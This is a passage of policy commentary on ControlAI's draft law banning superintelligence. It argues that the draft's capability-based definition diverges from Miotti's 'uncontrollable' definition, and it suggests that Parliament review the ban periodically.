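Miotti avoids the difficulty by defining superintelligence as swarms of AI systems "which no human can control". By that definition, a safe superintelligence is a contradiction, and people would lose nothing by banning superintelligence forever. But his group's draft defines it by what the AI could do to the state, and an AI under perfect human control might be able to do the same things. The law would then ban AI that Miotti's argument gives no reason to ban.

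ControlAI's draft already contains a procedure that could deal with this. Ministers would have to review the precautions against dangerous skills at least every six months and explain to Parliament why the precautions restrict no more than the threat requires. The draft doesn't require them to justify its ban on superintelligence in the same way. Adding that duty would give Parliament a regular chance to ask whether the reason for the ban still held. It would also give the companies a regular chance to lobby for lifting the ban, so a campaigner who expected them to win eventually might prefer a law without that duty.
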